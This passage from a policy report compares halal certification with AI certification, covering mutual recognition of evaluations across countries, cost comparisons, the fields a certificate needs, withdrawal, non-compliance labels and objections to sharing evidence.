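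Stein and colleagues studied nine American systems for auditing risky industries, and found governments more involved where outsiders could suffer serious harm, risks were uncertain, checks were expensive and the information was sensitive. In aviation, public bodies help design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government judges only the auditors. The study did not measure which systems worked best, so it cannot prove that governments should test AI themselves. Still, its recommendation that they run the most critical model tests seems sensible. A government tester is less dependent on the developer, but a rival government may trust it less than a private tester, as the American and Chinese evaluations described earlier suggest.

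### Who could settle a dispute

Halal authorities can turn to religious scholars, who are trained in the subject and whom many believers consider entitled to rule on it. When Malaysia needed to know how much alcohol a soft drink may contain, its national fatwa committee gave a figure that the rest of the system could then apply.

In AI, the knowledge and the right to decide belong to different bodies. Engineers on a standards committee can choose a good way to measure the gap between men's and women's rejection rates, but no one has authorised them to decide how large a gap is fair. A parliament can decide that, but only for its own country, and it may know little about the measurement. Courts can settle what a law means, as the EU's highest court did twice for data transfers to America, but only after years of litigation and only within their own territory. The international network of government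 institutes has expertise and members on several continents, but no power over regulators. METR also has expertise, but it has no public mandate.

The experts also disagree among themselves. METR writes that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure what to make of it. Even a council of AI scholars with full legal authority would have struggled to give a clear ruling.

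However, religious authority has not resolved every difference between countries' halal rules. Scholars in Malaysia and Indonesia set different limits on alcohol, for example, and jurists still disagree about gelatine. Countries trade halal goods despite these disagreements, so AI regulators may not need a supreme authority either.

Having no religious authority helps AI certification in some respects. Muslim organisations objected to outsiders writing the European halal standard, but nobody makes that objection to a Japanese engineer helping to write a cybersecurity standard for Brazil. Engineers who disagree about whether a safeguard works can often run another experiment, which would not help jurists decide whether Islamic law permits mechanical slaughter.

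### Where AI should be easier

Indonesia's halal agency had to consider 199 foreign certifiers, which deal with many farms, slaughterhouses and factories. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment by a single organisation in which four of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, took part. A competent assessment of a few dozen models could be useful to almost every government. Copies of a model are also identical, so results from a laboratory in Singapore can apply directly in Brazil if the developer offers the same version with the same settings in both places.

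Small countries have a strong reason to use such results. Stein and colleagues estimate that public bodies in large jurisdictions such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI. Few governments could hire that many specialists, and it would be wasteful for all of them to try.

But because there are so few AI developers, each one also has more power over its assessors. A halal certifier that offends one poultry plant can find other work, while an AI evaluator that loses access to OpenAI or Anthropic loses a large part of its field. The four companies in METR's pilot were all American, so it offers little evidence that Chinese developers would give the same assessors access, or that American developers would give access to Chinese assessors.

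The advantage also shrinks further down the supply chain. A few companies may build the underlying models, but thousands of others add their own instructions, data and tools, and anyone can modify a model whose developer has released it for download. An assessment of the model underlying a hiring tool is like a halal certificate for the gelatine in a sweet. The certifier of the finished product needs it, but still has to check everything else that went into the product.

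## Which parts of an AI certificate could be recognised across borders?

Countries could accept one another's technical evidence about an AI system well before they accept one another's verdicts. A regulator in Brazil could use test results from a laboratory in Singapore and still decide for itself whether the results are good enough. Published proposals differ in how much of that decision a country would hand over to another, and none includes a trial between two countries' authorities.

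### Four proposals

*Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (Kulothungan and Gupta, 2025) makes the most far-reaching proposal, for mutual recognition agreements that would let a system certified in one region operate in another if it met a shared baseline of safety and ethics. The governments would also recognise each other's data protection, so that personal data could cross the border. This is closer to equivalence than to the usual mutual recognition agreement, because an American authority would have to accept approval under the EU's AI Act as sufficient for the American market.

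Kulothungan and Gupta base their case on a comparison of American, European and Asian policy, with driverless cars as the main example. They show that rules differ, but they don't test an agreement or estimate what one would cost. They also don't say what the ethical baseline would contain, which is the part governments are least likely to agree on. Recognition of data protection has a poor record across the Atlantic, where the EU's highest court has annulled two decisions that recognised American protections as adequate.

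Faveri and colleagues propose using certification as a "unifying layer" over shared standards. A company would get two certificates, one for how it manages AI and one for the product. Accreditation bodies would extend their worldwide recognition arrangement to AI, and governments would favour certified systems when they buy. Authorities would accept a foreign certifier's assessment against a narrow set of common standards, and each country could add its own priorities. Under the roadmap for governments, recognition of foreign audits would come two to four years after the start, following work on common definitions and pilot schemes.

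The evidence for this plan is four case histories, from nanotechnology, environmental data, telecommunications and the internet. The nanotechnology case is the most useful. In 2011 the European Commission defined "nanomaterial" before standard methods for measuring one existed, and a costly project later had to develop them. This is a good reason to agree on AI tests before writing limits into law. But the case is a weak guide to recognition where values conflict, because laboratories that measure particles don't have to decide questions such as how a chatbot should describe a massacre.

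Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a "nutrition label" for AI, a standard, machine-readable file giving the system's version, intended use, data sources, test results and known limitations. Each country would accept the same figures but apply its own legal limits to them. The proposal is modelled on the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, which spread because the US government required it from suppliers rather than through a treaty. Wasi and colleagues expect large government buyers to start requiring AI labels within two years, and think standards bodies might adopt the format after four or five. They give a worked example for an invented hiring tool but report no trial of the label.

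A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee and colleagues want safety cases to have components that a developer could switch on or adjust for each jurisdiction, so that authorities could share the evidence and some of the reasoning. They leave the design of those components to future work.

In a case study by Lee and colleagues, an AI model replaced one of the two people who normally score bids for government contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0 percent of the time, while a person and the AI were inconsistent 2.8 percent of the time. The difference of 0.2 percentage points could easily be chance. Lee and colleagues had set 5 percent as the acceptable limit. A foreign authority could treat the measurement and the limit differently, accepting the 2.8 percent figure but judging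 a 5 percent limit far too lax.

Qiao and colleagues suggest that governments first compare methods and test models jointly, and only later explore recognising one another's results. That order seems right, because small differences in set-up easily changed the scores in the government institutes' joint tests.

### Shared evidence, separate judgements

These proposals can be combined into a modular design. A developer would send a fixed version of its system to a laboratory that all participating countries recognise. The laboratory would run an agreed set of tests and put the results in a common file. Each country's authority would then compare the results with its own limits, add any tests that only it requires, and make its own decision.

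A hypothetical label from Wasi and colleagues, for a tool that ranks CVs, shows how countries could reach different verdicts from the same file. The share of qualified applicants whom the tool favours differs by 4 percentage points between the sexes, and the label's limit is 5. The least successful age group is selected at 82 percent of the rate of the most successful, against a minimum of 80 percent. A country with the same limits could approve the tool, while one that allowed a gap of only 3 points between the sexes could reject it without running a new test. New York could not reach a verdict from the label alone, because its audits also cover race and ethnicity, for which the label has no figures. A shared assessment therefore has to measure everything that any participating country intends to judge, or leave the missing measurements to the national part.

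*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) recommends a similar division between industries. General standards would define the tests but contain no limits for particular sectors. A separate profile for medical triage could then set the minimum accuracy, using the same tests. The provider's file would include a table linking each piece of evidence to the legal provision it supports. Countries could use the same arrangement, with national profiles in place of medical ones.

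A good assessment can be legally useless without such a table of links. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) assessed a system that recognises emotions in faces, using a detailed catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so the work did not count as a conformity assessment under the AI Act.

| Part of the certificate | Could another country accept it? |
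|---|---|
| Which system and version the laboratory tested | Yes, since this is a matter of fact |
| Results of security and accuracy tests | Yes, if the test conditions resemble local use |
| Findings about how the developer manages AI | Yes, though countries may give them different weight |
| A pass against a legal limit | Only if its own limit on the same measure is no stricter |
| Compliance with a value requirement | Usually not, so the importing country decides |

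Where national demands conflict outright, as American and Chinese ones do on political history, the seller would need separate versions. A political filter might also change how the system handles other requests, so the laboratory would have to repeat at least some of the shared tests on the second version.

### What ten countries could save

To compare arrangements, suppose a company wants to sell its hiring tool in ten countries. The technical assessment costs 100 and each country's own part costs 15. These prices are invented and could be in any currency.

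| Arrangement | Calculation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate certifications | 10 × (100 + 15) | 1,150 |
| One shared technical assessment | 100 + (10 × 15) | 250 |
| A shared assessment three times as large, to cover every country's questions | 300 + (10 × 15) | 450 |
| A shared assessment, but three countries insist on their own as well | 100 + (3 × 100) + (10 × 15) | 550 |

The shared assessment would cut the company's bill by 78 percent. Even if the assessment were three times as large, the company would save more than half. It would save less if it sold in fewer countries. In two countries, it would pay 130 instead of 230.

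Actual savings would probably be smaller than the example suggests. Companies already reuse much of their paperwork, and few would pay for ten full certifications. Most providers of hiring tools in the EU will assess their own products, so they would not pay a European certifier anyway. National parts may also cost more than 15, particularly if each country adds tests in its own languages. If each national part cost as much as the technical assessment, sharing that assessment would cut the total by 45 percent, from 2,000 to 1,100.

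Governments would also have costs if each pair of the ten countries signed a separate agreement. They would need 45 agreements (10 × 9 ÷ 2), and 20 countries would need 190. Each agreement might have its own list of laboratories, joint committee and procedure for suspending a laboratory that performs badly. One common arrangement would avoid this duplication.

A common arrangement has to suit its most cautious member. Members of the Common Criteria arrangement for IT security, for example, lowered the level of evaluation they recognised. The ten countries could start by recognising basic security and accuracy tests, then let smaller groups recognise more, as European governments already do for smart cards.

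### What the certificate has to say

A foreign authority can use a certificate only if it can tell what the assessor examined and whether the result still holds.

| Item | What the certificate should state | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The version number, a fingerprint of the model's files, and the instructions, tools and filters in use | The seller replaces the model and keeps the mark |
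| Scope | The intended use, languages and users, and any forbidden uses | An employer uses a tool tested on English CVs to rank Telugu ones |
| Tests | The date, set-up, number of attempts, result and margin of error of each test | Two laboratories report different scores and nobody can tell why |
| Assessor | Its name, its accreditation for this kind of work, what it had access to, and whether the developer removed anything | A heavily redacted review looks like a complete one |
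| Payer | Who paid, whether the fee depended on the result, and whether another assessor had refused a certificate | The developer tries several assessors and reports only the success |
| Expiry | An end date, and the changes that would end the certificate sooner | An old result continues to count after new attacks appear |
| Withdrawal | Where to check the current status, and who must inform other countries | A certificate cancelled in one country still works in nine others |

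The test results should also separate what a model can do without safeguards from what users can make it do with them on. Qiao and colleagues ask evaluators to report both. An authority planning to allow downloads of the model will care more about the first result, because people who download it may be able to remove the safeguards.

A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a model's files, and it changes if anyone alters them. An authority can check the fingerprint of a model it has downloaded, but not of one offered as an online service, because the provider keeps the files. With an online service, the authority would have to trust the provider's statement or repeat a few tests and see whether the answers match.

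The label from Wasi and colleagues has many of these fields, including a fingerprint and a list of forbidden uses, such as rejecting or hiring people without human review. It has no expiry date. It includes a fingerprint for a third-party report but omits who wrote the report and who paid for it.

Wasi and colleagues also propose a digital signature, which would reveal if anyone changed the figures after the assessor signed them. Such a signature would have hindered the smugglers accused of printing their own halal marks in Malaysia, but it cannot show that the original tests were honest. The researchers acknowledge this, and want independent auditors to be able to repeat the evaluation on exactly the same test data.

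Withdrawal is the hardest item to get right, because the reason for it determines which countries should act. Suppose South Korea withdraws the hiring tool's certificate. If the tool broke a limit that only Korea sets, Brazil needs to know but has no reason to withdraw its own approval. If the laboratory invented its results, all ten countries have relied on false evidence and should suspend their approvals while they check. A country that withdraws a certificate therefore has to tell the others which part of it failed.

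The certifier could post the notice in a shared public register on the day it acts, and authorities and customers could set their software to check the register automatically. Lee and colleagues sketch a registry of verified safety cases that could serve as this register. Once the notice is posted, a provider can remove or replace an online system within hours. If people have downloaded the model, the notice can warn them, but they will still have their copies.

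### Labels for products that fail a value requirement

A country can sometimes require a notice on a product that fails its value requirements instead of banning it. Indonesia does this with pork and alcohol, which must carry a non-halal notice. According to DFAT, the notice must be difficult to remove, and the list of ingredients must print the non-halal ones in a different colour. A chatbot could carry a similar notice stating, for example, that it will not discuss certain political events, or that no religious authority has reviewed its answers about Islamic law.

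Such labels suit requirements that protect the person who chooses the product. A Muslim user could avoid the unreviewed chatbot, much as a Muslim shopper avoids pork. But a label on a hiring tool would inform the employer rather than the applicants, who bear the consequences. A label would also not satisfy a government that wants to keep information from circulating. China's regulator, for example, would be very unlikely to accept a chatbot that discussed Tiananmen Square freely, even with a warning label.

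The wording of an AI label should also distinguish a product that failed a requirement from one that nobody has assessed. Before Indonesia postponed its October 2026 deadline, Juwita reported that products without a certificate would have to declare that they did not comply with Islamic law, which could hurt their sales. A biscuit with no forbidden ingredients would then have carried much the same declaration as a pork sausage if its maker had not found a certifier in time.

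Most people will use a model through another company's product, so the notice has to appear there too. Indonesia exempts food imported in bulk from its halal label, though not from certification. A model sold to developers is a little like bulk food. Each company that builds a service on the model would have to show the notice to its own users.

Exporters may resist even an accurate label. For example, Indonesia's trade deal with the United States would stop Indonesia from requiring a non-halal notice on American goods.

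### Two postponed deadlines

In 2026, Indonesia and the EU both postponed certification deadlines less than a week before they were due. The EU extended its deadline by 16 months for AI systems with a listed use, and Indonesia extended its deadline by two years for imported food.

Indonesia already had written halal requirements but too few certifiers, so approving more foreign ones would have eased the shortage directly. The EU was short of notified bodies and also lacked most of its standards, which had already missed their original 2025 target, according to *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*. Recognising foreign certifiers would not have solved the lack of standards, because a certifier in Seoul cannot assess a product against an unfinished European standard.

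A postponement is only a rough sign of how ready a system is, since lobbying or trade pressure can also cause one. Repeated delays can also make people less ready. A manufacturer that paid for Indonesian certification in time for 2024, then saw the deadline move, and move again in 2026, may wait longer to prepare for 2028.

Governments could give better evidence of their readiness by publishing the number of standards finished, assessors approved and applications waiting. They could then set each deadline a fixed time after those numbers reach an agreed level. This would matter even more under a modular design, because each national part needs its own written requirement and people competent to judge it. Countries that were ready could begin without waiting for all ten countries to be ready.

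### Objections to sharing evidence

Technical evidence always reflects values, because somebody has to choose what to test. The proposed AI label, for example, mainly covers bias, energy use and the origin of data. A government that cares little about energy might wonder why a developer must measure it, while a Chinese regulator would find nothing about the political risks that its own tests cover. The choice of fairness measure can also decide whether a hiring tool looks fair.

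The participating countries can reduce this problem but not remove it. The common file should report each result separately, because a single safety score would hide the weight given to each. Wasi and colleagues would require developers to name the measure they chose and explain the choice. Any country should also be able to add a test at the seller's expense. But a harm that no participating government thought to measure would not appear in the file, and the authorities might wrongly take its absence as evidence that the system is safe.

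Countries that share evidence also share its mistakes. Suppose each assessment has a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous fault. If ten countries test a faulty product separately, and their errors are independent, two of them will admit it on average. If all ten rely on one assessment, the average is still two, but either all ten admit the product or none does. For a hiring tool, the shared mistake is worse in one respect, because no country has a more careful assessor who caught the fault and can warn the others.

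The comparison is different for a model that someone could use to attack hospitals anywhere in the world, because one careless approval may be enough to endanger everybody. With one shared test, the chance that the model is admitted is 20 percent. With ten separate tests, the chance that at least one country admits it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. Separate testing protects people against such a model only if the countries that find the fault can persuade the rest to act on it.

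A second laboratory would help in both situations. If both had to pass the product and their errors were independent, the chance of missing the fault would fall to 4 percent. In the ten-country example, the total cost would rise from 250 to 350, still less than a third of the cost of separate certification. The laboratories would need different methods as well as different owners. Two laboratories that ask the same questions and use the same AI model to mark the answers are likely to miss the same faults.

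Small states have reason to fear having to accept rules written elsewhere. In their plan, Wasi and colleagues expect smaller countries to adopt whatever label format large buyers and cloud companies have already made standard, because designing an alternative would cost too much. These countries would keep their own limits, but a limit on something the label does not measure is of little use. Faveri and colleagues warn that poorer countries already have little representation in standards work, and propose funding their participation.

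Many of these countries cannot test advanced models today, so they often have to trust a foreign verdict or do without one. Access to the full results would give them more control than either option. That access would be of little use without people who can interpret the results, which is why Qiao and colleagues call for low-cost tools, materials in local languages and long-term technical support. A common arrangement with one vote per member would also serve small states better than separate deals, in which a large country can bargain with each one alone.

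The last worry is that recognition will lower standards to those of the weakest certifier, since companies gain more from finding a lenient certifier when one report is accepted in ten markets. To guard against this, the countries would need to approve laboratories by name for specific kinds of work and share a register of refusals.

The authorities could also repeat some of the tests, which is easier for AI than for meat because the second laboratory can examine an identical copy. If together they repeat a randomly chosen tenth of all assessments, and one laboratory has falsified 20, the chance that none of those 20 is chosen is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. Repeating a test will not expose a laboratory that reports honestly but chooses easy questions, so the countries would have to set a common minimum standard for the tests.

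A country that still distrusted a particular laboratory could refuse its reports and require a new assessment. In the example, the seller would then pay 100 more but keep the savings in the other nine countries.
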